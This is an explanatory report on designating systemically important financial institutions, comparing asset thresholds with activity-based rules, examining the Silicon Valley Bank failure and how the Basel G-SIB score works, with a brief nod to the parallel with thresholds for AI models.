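# Designating systemically important financial institutions by size or by activity, and the parallel with AI thresholds

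## What does it mean to designate a firm as systemically important?

A systemically important financial institution, or SIFI, is a financial firm whose distress or failure could seriously damage the wider economy. The largest banks fit this definition, and insurers, asset managers and finance companies can too. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, governments set out to identify such firms before they got into trouble and to hold them to stricter rules than their competitors faced. The main American law for this, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, created the Financial Stability Oversight Council ("the Council"), a committee of financial regulators led by the Treasury Secretary. Designation is the Council's formal decision to place a named nonbank, meaning a financial company that is not a bank or bank holding company, under the supervision of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

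People often frame the dispute over this power as size versus activity. A rule can cover every firm above a fixed amount of assets, or it can rest on a wider assessment of the harm a firm's failure would do. Regulators can also restrict a risky product, whoever sells it, without designating any firm. Legislators writing rules for the most advanced AI models face a similar choice between thresholds based on the computation used to train a model and thresholds based on the dangerous things the finished model can do.

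### How one failure reaches other firms

A financial firm's failure can harm other financial firms, because they hold its debts as assets, often lend it cash that they count on getting back the next morning, and own much the same securities. If the failing firm sells its holdings in a hurry, prices fall for everyone who owns them. Lenders who cannot tell which firms have losses also tend to pull back from all of them, which adds to the damage. By contrast, when an airline goes bankrupt, its owners and lenders lose money but its rivals gain passengers.

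Lehman Brothers, an investment bank with more than $600 billion in assets, funded long-term assets such as commercial property with short-term loans that it had to renew constantly, many of them overnight. Lenders began to doubt the property's value and stopped renewing the loans, and Lehman filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. Hedge funds that had left securities with its London arm could not get them back. Trading partners had to replace large numbers of derivatives contracts at once, and lenders began to ask which of the surviving investment banks looked most like Lehman.

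The Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund, was one of Lehman's creditors. Money market funds hold short-term debt, and investors treat them much like bank accounts because the funds aim to keep every share worth exactly one dollar. Lehman's debt made up a little over 1 percent of the Reserve fund's assets, which was enough to bring its share price down to 97 cents on 16 September. Investors rushed to withdraw money from that fund and then from others like it. The funds bought less commercial paper, the short-term debt that ordinary companies use to pay wages and suppliers, and within days the Treasury guaranteed fund shares. The Reserve fund, at roughly $60 billion, was about a tenth of Lehman's size. The danger came mostly from the industry-wide practice of promising a fixed price and quick withdrawal on assets that could lose value.

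American International Group (AIG), an insurer with about $1 trillion in assets, had sold banks credit default swaps on mortgage securities. These contracts pay the buyer if a bond or loan defaults. State insurance supervisors oversaw AIG's insurance subsidiaries, but a different unit sold the swaps. As the securities lost value and rating agencies cut AIG's credit rating, AIG had to hand over collateral under the contracts, and it ran short of cash. Its failure would have left banks in the United States and Europe without the swaps' protection in the week they needed it. The Federal Reserve agreed on 16 September to lend AIG up to $85 billion.

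The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025) lists Lehman, AIG and the investment bank Bear Stearns among the nonbanks whose distress deepened the crisis. According to the Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023), Congress created the designation power in response to the damage done by nonbanks that were complex, closely tied to other firms, heavily indebted and poorly regulated, as well as large.

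### What Congress gave the Council

The Council has ten voting members: the Treasury Secretary, who chairs it, the heads of eight federal financial regulators, and an independent insurance expert appointed by the President. Designating a nonbank requires the votes of at least two-thirds of the voting members then serving, or seven if every seat is filled. The Treasury Secretary must be among them and can therefore block any designation. Each agency head votes individually, even those who lead commissions that decide their own business by majority vote. The Congressional Research Service points out that new members may reverse their predecessors' designations for reasons unrelated to changes at the firm.

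Congress made the Council a weaker body than the dedicated systemic risk regulator some observers had wanted. The Council cannot set a capital requirement or ban a product. Its strongest power is to decide which companies fall under another regulator's rules.

That power comes from section 113 of the Act. In the text of the U.S. Code, the Council may designate a nonbank on either of two grounds. One is that "material financial distress" at the company could pose a threat to US financial stability. The other is that the company's activities could pose such a threat because of their size, their mix, their links to other firms or one of several similar features that the section lists. (The statute's word for the decision is "determination"; the Council uses that word and "designation" interchangeably.)

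Under the distress ground, the Council supposes that the company is in deep trouble and traces what would happen to everyone else. The section's wording does not require the Council to show that such trouble is likely. Whether it should estimate the likelihood anyway was disputed in the lawsuit that ended the designation of the insurer MetLife, and the Council's guidance on this question has changed.

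The activities ground does not require a failure, so a healthy company could qualify because of the type and amount of business it does. The distinction between size and activity also starts to blur here, because Congress put "size" and "mix" in the same list, and both words describe the company's activities.

Both grounds depend on the phrase "threat to the financial stability of the United States", which Congress left undefined. In March 2026 the Council proposed reading it as a threat of severe damage to the broader economy (Federal Register, 2026), a higher bar than the 2023 reading it would replace.

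Congress also listed ten factors that the Council must consider. They fall roughly into these groups:

- **The company's own fragility:** its leverage (how much it borrows relative to its own capital), its off-balance-sheet exposures (commitments such as guarantees that do not appear among its debts), the amount and nature of its financial assets, and its liabilities, including how far it relies on short-term funding.
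- **Its ties to others:** its transactions and relationships with other significant nonbanks and bank holding companies.
- **What the economy would lose:** its importance as a source of credit for households, businesses and state and local governments and of liquidity for the financial system, and, as a separate factor, its importance as a source of credit for low-income, minority or underserved communities.
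- **The kind of business it is:** how far it manages assets for others rather than owning them, and the nature, scope, size, scale, concentration, interconnectedness and mix of its activities.
- **Existing oversight:** the degree to which other financial regulators already supervise it.

A catch-all lets the Council add any other risk-related factor it thinks appropriate, which is why some accounts list eleven factors. Congress attached no weights or minimum values, so two different Councils could reach different decisions about companies with the same balance sheet without either misreading the list. Total assets, the figure that dominates public discussion, is not a separate factor. The closest entries are the amount and nature of the company's financial assets and the word "size" in the list of activities.

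### What follows from designation

Section 165 requires the Federal Reserve to set stricter standards for nonbanks that the Council has designated and for bank holding companies with at least $250 billion in total assets. These standards must include capital requirements and leverage limits, liquidity requirements, risk management rules, limits on concentration, and a resolution plan, in which the company explains how it could fail in a rapid and orderly way. The Federal Reserve must also test every year whether these companies have enough capital to absorb losses in bad economic conditions.

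Several of these rules are direct responses to the 2008 financial crisis. For instance, a covered company cannot have more than 25 percent of its capital stock and surplus at risk with any one outside company, so that a single failure cannot easily bring down its creditors. If the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, jointly find a company's resolution plan not credible and the company does not fix it in time, they can restrict its growth or activities. After two more years without an adequate plan, they can order it to sell parts of the business.

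Congress designed this regime with banks in mind and knew it might fit other companies badly. If capital rules do not suit a company's business, for example because it mainly manages other people's investments, the Federal Reserve may substitute other controls that are similarly strict. This approach has had little testing. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Council has designated four nonbanks since 2010, and all four had lost the status by 2018.

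### The powers over activities

The Act's second route covers activities. Under section 120, as set out in the U.S. Code, the Council may recommend that existing regulators apply new or stricter standards to a financial activity or practice, or prohibit it. The Council must first find that the activity could create or increase the risk of serious problems spreading among financial companies and markets, or to underserved communities. It must also consult the regulators, invite public comment and consider the cost to long-term economic growth.

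A recommendation under section 120 does not bind anyone. The regulator must either impose the recommended standards, or similar ones that the Council accepts, or explain in writing within 90 days why it will not. If no federal or state regulator has authority over a nonbank that conducts the activity, the Council can only recommend legislation to Congress. The Council has used section 120 once, for the money market fund reforms of 2012, and the Congressional Research Service reports that Congress has acted on none of the Council's recommendations for legislation. This is a short record for a tool that many people present as the alternative to designation, although regulators also coordinate informally without it.

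Title VIII of the Act gives the Council a stronger power over a narrower field, the systems that move money and securities between financial institutions. By the same two-thirds vote including the chair, the Council can designate "financial market utilities", such as clearing houses, whose failure could spread serious credit or liquidity problems. It can also designate a payment, clearing or settlement activity, which subjects the institutions that carry it out to risk management standards. The U.S. Code (2010) requires the Council to weigh the total value of the transactions, the exposures between the parties, the links to other systems, and the effect a disruption would have on markets and institutions. Eight utilities have held this status continuously since 2012, while nonbank designations have been much less stable.

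### Three questions that "size versus activity" runs together

Disputes over designation get muddled because one slogan covers three separate choices.

The first is which measure identifies the target. It can be total assets, which are simple to count, or several indicators combined by formula or by judgement. Supervisors identify global systemically important banks using a score from the Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, that combines size with links to other firms, complexity and other indicators. US law uses both kinds of measure. Since 2018, a bank holding company that US rules identify as globally systemically important has counted as a $250 billion bank for section 165, whatever its actual assets.

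Regulators also choose whether to regulate firms or activities. Entity-based regulation applies to a particular firm as a whole, including its capital, its liquidity and its plan for failure. An activities-based approach deals with a risk by regulating a product or practice across all the firms that engage in it. When the Council proposed its new guidance in March 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he wanted to start with risky practices across markets "rather than single out individual firms", according to ABA Banking Journal's *FSOC proposes new guidelines for determining nonbank risks to financial stability* (2026). Under that proposal, the Council would watch markets for risky products and practices, work with existing regulators to deal with them, and turn to designation only if this did not adequately address the risk. The Council was still working to finalize the proposal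 in July 2026, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *READOUT* (2026).

The remaining choice is whether the trigger is automatic or a judgement. A bank that grows past $250 billion in assets enters the stricter regime automatically, whereas a nonbank enters only if the Council decides to designate it. The exception is a large bank holding company that took government capital during the crisis. It cannot escape the regime by giving up its holding company, because the law would then automatically treat it as a designated nonbank. Zions, a bank that gave up its holding company, had to appeal to the Council to leave the regime, and won in 2018.

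The main powers combine the answers in different ways:

| Power | What picks out the target | What the rules cover | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 165, largest banks | Total assets of $250 billion or more | The whole firm | Automatic |
| Section 165, banks with $100–250 billion | Assets as a floor, then riskiness, complexity and other factors | The whole firm | Federal Reserve's judgement |
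| Section 165, global systemically important banks | A multi-factor score | The whole firm | Automatic |
| Section 113, nonbanks | Ten factors and a catch-all | The whole firm | Council vote |
| Section 120 | The scale, concentration and interconnectedness of an activity, among other features | The activity | Council recommendation, then each regulator's decision |
| Title VIII | Transaction value, exposures, links and the effect of a disruption | A utility, or an activity across institutions | Council vote |

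The activities ground of section 113 combines activity-based selection with entity-based regulation, and this is the combination most likely to mislead. The Council selects a company because of what it does, but the rules that follow bind the whole company. Conversely, the Council can make a section 120 recommendation because of an activity's scale, without singling out any firm.

An objection on one of these points therefore does not settle the others. If total assets are a poor guide to danger, regulators could use a better measure and still supervise whole firms. A company that finds the Council's judgement unpredictable might prefer an automatic rule, even one that covers the whole firm. But under an automatic rule, a small amount of growth can bring a large change in obligations. In section 165, Congress told the Federal Reserve to avoid, as far as possible, sharp jumps in its standards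 when a company's risk factors change only slightly, although the $250 billion threshold itself creates such a jump.

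## How do asset thresholds work for banks, and what did the failure of Silicon Valley Bank show?

A bank becomes subject to the stricter rules automatically when its holding company's total assets, averaged over four quarters, reach $250 billion, whereas a nonbank must be designated by a vote. A bank can therefore predict when it will reach the threshold, and can slow its growth or sell assets to stay below it. This rule is simple, but it requires Congress to choose a number, and Congress has set two very different thresholds since 2010.

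### From $50 billion to $250 billion

The Dodd-Frank Act originally set the section 165 threshold at $50 billion. Congress raised it to $250 billion in the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act of 2018 ("the 2018 law"). Inflation and growth explain little of the increase. The US economy grew by a bit under 40 percent in dollar terms between 2010 and 2018, so a threshold that kept pace would have reached only about $70 billion. The larger increase reflected a change in Congress's view of which banks matter. Supporters of the 2018 law argued that the old threshold unnecessarily covered regional lenders with ordinary business models, whose failure the financial system could absorb.

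The 2018 law lets the Federal Reserve decide whether to apply the stricter standards to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets. The Fed could have decided bank by bank, but its 2019 tailoring rule covers every bank holding company with at least $100 billion. Entry is therefore automatic in practice for this group too, though the requirements are lighter. In a companion rule in the Federal Register (2019), the three federal bank regulators used the same framework for capital and liquidity requirements.

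The tailoring rule sorts banks into four categories by total assets and four other indicators. The first of these, cross-jurisdictional activity, is what a bank owes parties abroad plus what they owe it. Short-term wholesale funding is money that institutions and other large providers could withdraw within a year, weighted by how easily they could withdraw it. Nonbank assets are those held by subsidiaries that are not banks, such as securities dealers. Off-balance-sheet exposure includes commitments such as credit lines that customers have not yet drawn.

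A bank's category determines, among other things, how much of the liquidity coverage ratio (LCR) it must meet. Under the full LCR, a bank must hold enough high-quality liquid assets (cash and securities that are easy to sell) to cover its net cash outflows over 30 days of stress.

| Category | Which banks | LCR | Federal Reserve stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | The eight US global systemically important banks | Full | Every year |
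| II | $700 billion or more in assets, or $100 billion or more with at least $75 billion of cross-jurisdictional activity | Full | Every year |
| III | $250 billion or more in assets, or $100 billion or more with at least $75 billion of wholesale funding, nonbank assets or off-balance-sheet exposure | Full or 85 percent, depending on wholesale funding | Every year |
| IV | All others with $100 billion or more | None, or 70 percent once wholesale funding reaches $50 billion | Every two years |

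The Federal Reserve was still using these categories in March 2026, according to *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board* in National Mortgage News.

SVB Financial Group, the parent company of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), is an example of how the sorting works. At the end of 2022, it had $212 billion in assets. It was not a global systemically important bank, so Category I did not apply. Category II did not apply either, because its assets were far below $700 billion and its cross-jurisdictional activity was below $75 billion. It was in Category IV rather than Category III because its assets were below $250 billion and it was below $75 billion on each of the other three indicators. If $75 billion of its assets had been nonbank assets, it would have been in Category III with the same total assets.

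### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

SVB served technology and life sciences start-ups and the venture capital funds that finance them. According to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, the group's assets grew 271 percent between the end of 2018 and the end of 2021, while the banking industry grew 29 percent. Start-ups were raising money at a record pace and depositing it at SVB. The bank put much of that money into long-dated, government-backed mortgage securities, which carried almost no risk of default but lost market value when interest rates rose in 2022. Accounting rules let SVB keep recording most of its securities at cost because it had classified them as ones it would hold until they matured.

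About 94 percent of the group's deposits were uninsured. US deposit insurance covers $250,000 per depositor at each bank, so a start-up that has just raised $20 million and keeps it at one bank has almost all of it uninsured. Such a customer has a strong reason to withdraw its money as soon as it seriously doubts the bank's safety.

On 8 March 2023 the group announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise new capital. The next day depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, roughly a quarter of SVB's deposits, and SVB told its supervisors to expect more than $100 billion of further withdrawals on 10 March. California's bank regulator closed the bank that morning. By comparison, Washington Mutual lost about 10 percent of its deposits over 16 days in September 2008, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size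 of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison*.

On 12 March the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) invoked the systemic risk exception. The law normally requires the FDIC to handle a failed bank at the least cost to its insurance fund, which often leaves uninsured depositors with losses. The exception allows more generous treatment if all three agree that the normal approach would seriously harm the economy or financial stability. All SVB depositors had access to their money on 13 March, as did depositors of Signature Bank in New York, which regulators closed the same weekend. The Federal Reserve's inspector general, quoted by beSpacific, estimated that SVB's failure cost the insurance fund $16.1 billion.

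SVB was the 16th-largest US bank and Signature the 29th. Signature had no holding company, so section 165 would not have covered it at any size. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wrote that contagion from SVB posed "systemic consequences not contemplated by the Federal Reserve's tailoring framework", according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*. The strongest evidence against the $250 billion threshold is that officials had classed SVB as a modest risk to the system, then treated it as systemic within two days of its closure.

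### What the earlier rules would have required

Staying under $250 billion only partly spared SVB from the post-crisis rules. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* describes SVB as "subject to heightened standards because of its size". But it was in the lightest category, and several of the standards had not yet taken effect because of long transition periods.

A bank that crosses $100 billion in assets by 30 September becomes subject to the Federal Reserve's stress tests from January of the second calendar year afterwards. SVB's parent crossed in 2021, so it became subject to them in 2023. But the Federal Reserve tests Category IV banks, which included SVB's parent, only in even-numbered years, so its first test would have come in 2024, a year after the bank failed.

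The Federal Reserve also worked out what the pre-2018 rules would have required of the group. Those rules set two separate thresholds, which many accounts of the case merge. Under the $50 billion threshold, SVB would have faced annual stress tests from 2020, a resolution plan and stricter liquidity risk management. The full LCR had a different test, which covered banks with at least $250 billion in assets or at least $10 billion of foreign exposure on their balance sheets. SVB was too small to meet the asset threshold, but its foreign exposure passed $10 billion in the second quarter of 2020. Regulators had replaced that test in 2019, and this change, more than the rise in the section 165 threshold from $50 billion to $250 billion, freed SVB from the full LCR.

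Silicon Valley Bank's parent group would have failed the full liquidity coverage ratio (LCR) requirement in every month from March 2022 to February 2023. At the end of December 2022 it held about 91 percent of the liquid assets it needed, a shortfall of roughly $8 billion, and by the end of February the shortfall was about $14 billion. It would have passed a reduced requirement, set at 70 percent of the full LCR, in every one of those months. The reduced requirement was due to apply to the group from the last quarter of 2023, because its average wholesale funding had passed $50 billion in December 2022.

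An extra $14 billion would not have met withdrawals of $40 billion on one day and an expected $100 billion on the next. The LCR is designed for a month of stress, and this run took two days. A better argument for the old rules is that they would have forced a change much earlier. SVB would have had to publish its ratio every quarter and regularly test whether it could turn its liquid assets into cash. Its board would have found it hard to ignore a visible shortfall in the spring of 2022.

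The other requirements look less decisive. Under the old capital rules, the group would have had to count losses on the securities it classified as available for sale. This would have cut its main capital ratio at the end of 2022 from 12.1 percent to 10.4 percent, still well above the 7 percent required by the minimum and the standard buffer together. The larger losses, on securities it meant to hold to maturity, would still not have counted. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* points out that the harshest stress test scenario for 2022 assumed that interest rates on government debt would fall, so a bank whose problem was rising rates could have passed. The old rules also required banks to run their own tests with scenarios suited to their weaknesses, which might have helped more if SVB's managers had chosen the right scenarios.

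All of this assumes that SVB would have grown in the same way under the old rules. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that SVB might instead have kept its size or foreign exposure below the thresholds.

### The threshold or the supervisors?

The Federal Reserve (2023) called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement" and blamed its own supervisors as well as the bank. It also concluded that rule changes after 2018 had "combined to create a weaker regulatory framework" for a firm like SVB. Stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" (quoted in regreport.info's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB*, 2023), though they would probably have made the bank more resilient.

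On this reading, the threshold also did harm by shaping how supervisors worked. In July 2018 the Federal Reserve raised the threshold for its large-bank supervision program from $50 billion to $100 billion, which it estimated delayed closer supervision of SVB by at least three years. When the group crossed the threshold in 2021, a new team took over without a transition plan. Staff described a "cliff effect", and some said they had not stepped up their work as the bank approached $100 billion because senior officials worried about supervisors imposing the stricter standards early. The threshold therefore discouraged scrutiny just below it, during the years when SVB was growing fastest. As late as May 2021, supervisors rated the bank's management as satisfactory, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*.

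The rival reading is based on how much supervisors already knew. SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. Six of them, dating from November 2021, concerned liquidity, including the bank's emergency funding plan and the design of its internal stress tests. Supervisors did not issue a finding on its interest rate risk modelling until November 2022. They could have raised both problems without the stricter standards, because ordinary examinations cover liquidity and interest rate risk at banks of every size. The Congressional Research Service (2023) notes that the enhanced standards cover "a relatively narrow set of issues".

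An outside review later added support for this reading. Michelle Bowman, who became vice chair for supervision in 2025, commissioned it from Starling, an advisory firm, and presented preliminary findings in September 2026. *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (NBC Palm Springs, 2026) reports that Starling found supervisors knew or should have known about SVB's main weaknesses by March 2022 and did not act promptly. Starling attributed the delay to a long-standing fear of acting without certainty and to confusion over who could decide, and concluded that the 2018 changes did not cause it. The Federal Reserve had not released the full report, so outsiders could not check how Starling ruled out the 2018 changes.

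Both reviews may be biased. The law firm Davis Polk called the 2023 review essentially a self-assessment by supervisory staff, written under extreme time pressure. Those staff had an interest in blaming the rules. Starling's critics include Senator Elizabeth Warren, who said its review appeared to "rewrite history" and cited the firm's connections to Randal Quarles, the vice chair for supervision when the Federal Reserve wrote the tailoring rule. American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure* reported that policy analysts had voiced similar worries before the findings came out.

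The two reviews conflict less than the politics around them suggests. Starling asked why supervisors were slow to act once the weaknesses were visible. SVB had been in the large-bank program for a year by March 2022, so the threshold does little to explain delays after that date. The 2023 review examined, among other things, what the rules would have required, and its liquidity figures hold whether or not supervisors were timid. The reviews disagree about why supervisors were timid. Staff told the 2023 reviewers that they felt pressure under Quarles to reduce the burden on banks and gather more evidence before acting, although no formal policy required this. Starling attributed the timidity to a culture that predated Quarles and found no directive from him.

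The higher threshold seems to have made the failure more likely, though how much more is unknown, and competent supervision could probably have prevented it even with that threshold. The American Action Forum, a think tank critical of the 2023 review, argues that the Federal Reserve should have blamed inflation and its own interest rate increases rather than the 2018 law. The rate increases clearly mattered, but most banks survived them.

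### Would a multi-factor score have caught the bank?

The tailoring rule already used five measures, and SVB's parent was below the Category III threshold on all of them. The Federal Reserve had also considered sorting banks by the score it uses for global banks. That would probably have helped even less, because the score rises with cross-border business and complexity, and the group earned substantially all of its revenue from US clients.

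Wholesale funding was the only indicator that gave any warning, and the warning was late and weak. Deposits made up 89 percent of the group's liabilities, and 94 percent of them, more than $150 billion, were uninsured. Yet the group's weighted wholesale funding did not pass $50 billion until three months before the run, so the indicator must have counted most of these deposits at a small fraction of their face value or left them out.

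Other measures would have singled SVB out. At the end of 2022, securities made up 55 percent of the group's assets, against an average of 25 percent at other large banks (excluding the very largest). The uninsured share of its deposits was more than double the average of 41 percent, and a few large depositors held much of the money. The Texas Bankers Association's *FDIC releases analysis of 2023 bank failures* (2026) reports that the FDIC found this concentration at all three of the big banks that failed in spring 2023. SVB had also grown unusually fast. These measures bear on how likely a bank is to fail, and none is an indicator in the tailoring rule, which mostly measures how much damage a bank's failure would do.

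A fragility score could have flagged SVB, but it is easy to choose the right factors afterwards. The Federal Reserve concedes in its *Preface* (2023) that it wrote its review with the benefit of hindsight. To flag SVB, someone designing a score in 2019, after a decade of low interest rates, would have had to give heavy weight to losses from rising rates. The official stress scenario for 2022 suggests that few regulators were focused on that risk. The score would almost certainly have included capital, and SVB looked safer than its peers on that measure, with a ratio of 12 percent against their 10 percent.

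The old foreign-exposure test would have covered SVB, but only by luck. Start-up deposits and American mortgage securities caused the failure, and $10 billion of foreign exposure had little to do with either. Even a well-designed score would only have given supervisors a reason to look harder at a bank they were already criticizing. It could have changed the outcome only if it had triggered automatic consequences, such as a higher liquidity requirement once uninsured deposits passed a set share of the total.

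### Proposals to raise the thresholds in 2026

Much of the debate since 2025 has been about raising the thresholds again. In January 2026 Bowman suggested linking them to nominal GDP, the size of the economy in current dollars. This would raise the 2019 thresholds by 41.8 percent, according to the Risk.net analysis *Bowman's GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%*. The $100 billion threshold would become about $142 billion, and the $250 billion threshold about $355 billion. Five banks would leave Category III, and two more, Synchrony and Flagstar, would fall below the large-bank threshold.

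Two bank lobbies, the American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute, pressed for the change in June. They asked the Federal Reserve to adjust the thresholds for growth and inflation since 2019 and to index them automatically from then on (ABA Banking Journal, *ABA, BPI urge Fed to modernize regulatory tailoring thresholds*, 2026). Their basic argument is sound. If a threshold stays at $100 billion while prices rise and the economy grows, it gradually captures banks that are no more important than they were. Walker (2026), in *Fed tailoring review could ease requirements for six banks*, named American Express and the US arm of Deutsche Bank among the biggest potential beneficiaries.

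Only Congress can change the $250 billion threshold in section 165, because it is set by statute. The $100 billion floor and the dividing lines between categories come from the Federal Reserve's own rule, so the Fed can change them. It can exempt a $130 billion bank or apply lighter standards to a $300 billion one, but it cannot exempt the larger bank from the regime altogether.

Regulators can also change which banks a threshold covers without changing the number. In March 2026, the Federal Reserve issued a proposal on the capital surcharge for global banks that would alter how banks measure some of the indicators that determine their tailoring category. Separately, the FDIC has proposed raising the threshold for its resolution filings from $50 billion to $100 billion, according to Orrick (2026), a law firm. SVB's assets were twice the proposed threshold, so it would still have had to file.

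On 6 October Bowman said that the Federal Reserve would consider new asset thresholds later in the year, to be updated every five years for inflation and economic growth, according to The Standard's *Fed plans to overhaul bank supervision responsibilities, Bowman says*. She also announced a broader review of the tailoring framework and suggested that a bank's activities and risk profile could justify moving it between supervisory tiers, according to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026). As of 1 December the Federal Reserve was still developing the threshold proposal, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

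Indexing the thresholds would make little difference to a bank like SVB. It helps banks that grow in line with the economy, but SVB nearly quadrupled in three years, so it would have crossed an indexed $100 billion threshold soon after it crossed the fixed one. The transition periods matter more for such a bank, and indexing would not change the rule that gave SVB until 2024 to take its first stress test.

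## How well does asset size measure systemic importance?

Silicon Valley Bank was below the $250 billion threshold, but officials still treated its failure as a threat to the whole system. One case is not enough to judge whether total assets are a poor measure in general. To test that, most researchers have compared assets with another measure of systemic importance, the score that the Basel Committee calculates to identify global systemically important banks (G-SIBs).

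### How the Basel Committee scores a bank

The score estimates how much damage a bank's failure would do to the world economy. It does not account for how likely the bank is to fail, so a reckless bank and a cautious one with the same business get the same score.

The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* explains how the Committee scores banks' systemic importance. The Committee collects data from the world's 75 largest banks, plus any others that were on the previous year's list or that national supervisors add. Each bank reports 13 indicators in five categories, and each category counts for 20 percent of the score.

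| Category | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures: assets plus derivatives and off-balance-sheet commitments |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on other financial institutions; debts to them; securities the bank has issued |
| Substitutability | Securities held in custody for clients; payments; underwriting of new shares and bonds; trading volume |
| Complexity | Face value of privately negotiated derivatives; assets with no reliable market price; securities the bank may sell at any time |
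| Cross-border activity | Claims on foreign parties; debts to them |

For each indicator, a bank's score is its share of the total for all banks in the sample, in basis points (hundredths of a percent). A bank with 3 percent of the sample's total exposures scores 300 for size. The Committee averages the indicators within each category (underwriting and trading volume get half the weight of custody and payments), then averages the five category scores. A bank with an overall score of 130 or more is a G-SIB.

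A G-SIB must hold extra common equity, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first. The surcharge is 1 percent of risk-weighted assets for scores from 130 to 229, and it rises with each further 100 points to 1.5, 2, 2.5 and then 3.5 percent. Supervisors can override the formula, but the Committee expects this to be rare and does not let them use it to penalize a bank for looking likely to fail.

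The 2026 list of global systemic banks includes 29 banks, the same number as in 2025 (Gandel, 2026, *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*). JPMorgan Chase is the only one with a capital buffer of 2.5 percent. No bank is at 3.5 percent, a level the authorities try to keep empty to discourage further growth (the Hungarian news site Portfolio, 2026, *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát*).

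The Federal Reserve calculates a second surcharge for US banks, using short-term wholesale funding in place of substitutability, and applies whichever surcharge is higher.

### State Street's score, worked through

State Street, a Boston bank, mainly provides custody. It holds securities for pension funds and other investors, keeps records, collects dividends and settles trades. The securities belong to the clients, so they do not count as State Street's assets.

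The Office of Financial Research, a Treasury unit that supports the Council with data and analysis, reported the bank's indicators for the end of 2015 in *Size Alone is Not Sufficient to Identify Systemically Important Banks* (2017). At that time, the method used 12 indicators, which did not include trading volume, and gave equal weight to the three in the substitutability category.

| Category | Indicator scores (basis points) | Category score |
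|---|---|---|
| Size | 32 | 32 |
| Interconnectedness | 34, 174, 63 | 90.3 |
| Substitutability | Payments 320, custody 1,521, underwriting 0 | 613.7, capped at 500 |
| Complexity | 21, 123, 39 | 61 |
| Cross-border activity | 42, 75 | 58.5 |
| **Overall** | | **741.8 ÷ 5 = 148** |

State Street had about 0.3 percent of the sample's total exposures (roughly €230 billion) but 15 percent of the sample's assets in custody (roughly €19.5 trillion), based on the sample totals in the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*. On size alone it would have scored 32, far below the cut-off. Its actual score was 148, of which 100 points came from substitutability.

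The cap on substitutability dates from 2013, when the Committee found that the category was raising the scores of dominant custody, payments and underwriting banks more than it had intended. Without the cap, State Street would have scored 171 and had the same surcharge. The cap matters much more for JPMorgan, whose score on the same 2015 data would rise from 464 to 582 without it, increasing its surcharge under the international method from 2.5 to 3.5 percent.

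The Office of Financial Research argues that the method understates how much some banks matter, partly because of the cap and partly because the indicators measure how much business a bank does instead of how few firms provide the same service. In 2017 JPMorgan was about to stop settling trades in US government securities, which would leave BNY Mellon as the only bank providing that service. Neither BNY Mellon's score nor its surcharge would rise. An operational failure in 1985 had already left the same bank, then called the Bank of New York, unable to pass on securities it had received, and it had to borrow $23 billion from the Federal Reserve.

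Because every indicator is a share of a total, the score adjusts automatically for growth. The sample's total exposures rose from €66 trillion at the end of 2013 to €112 trillion at the end of 2024, so a bank needed about 70 percent more exposure to get the same size score. Bank lobbies want a similar adjustment for the Federal Reserve's dollar thresholds. But shares don't reflect changes that affect all banks equally. If every bank in the sample doubled its derivatives, no score would change, even though a failure might do more damage.

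### Comparing size with the score

At first sight, size measures systemic importance very well. The Cleveland Fed's *Sizing Up Systemic Risk*, also from 2017, found that a straight line based on banks' total exposures accounted for about 91 percent of the variation in their scores. The published statistics imply a sample of just over 100 observations. The line predicts a score of 147 for a bank with $1 trillion of exposures and 294 for one with $2 trillion.

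The commentary also used principal component analysis to find the single hidden factor that best accounts for the differences among banks. That factor accounted for more than 80 percent of the variation and had a 96 percent correlation with exposures.

Size and the score agree partly because size is one of the score's five categories, and the other indicators are also amounts of money, which tend to be larger at larger banks. For some banks, the fitted line is far off. State Street had exposures of about $250 billion, which would give it a score of about 37 on the line, a quarter of its actual score. The Cleveland Fed concluded that size dominates the score but that regulators should not ignore the other categories, because some smaller banks dominate a particular service.

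A second test showed how much the result depends on a few giant banks. In Money and Banking's *Size is Overrated*, the economists Stephen Cecchetti and Kermit Schoenholtz plotted systemic importance scores against total assets for 40 US bank holding companies at the end of 2016. Assets accounted for 87 percent of the variation in scores, but only 22 percent when the economists excluded the six banks with more than $800 billion in assets.

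Some of that fall is a statistical effect. Almost any relationship looks weaker over a narrower range, so the 22 percent does not prove that size stops mattering below $800 billion. But the narrower range is the one that matters for policy, because JPMorgan is clearly systemically important and the disputes are about banks with roughly $50 billion to $500 billion in assets. Within that group, size is a weak guide to the score.

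In the Office of Financial Research data, the two measures can diverge widely for individual companies. The asset figures below are from September 2016, and the scores are from the end of 2015.

| Company | Total assets ($ billions) | Basel score |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Bancorp | 454 | 41 |
| BNY Mellon | 374 | 160 |
| PNC | 369 | 34 |
| Capital One | 345 | 20 |
| TD (US operations) | 339 | 18 |
| HSBC (US operations) | 304 | 44 |
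| State Street | 256 | 148 |
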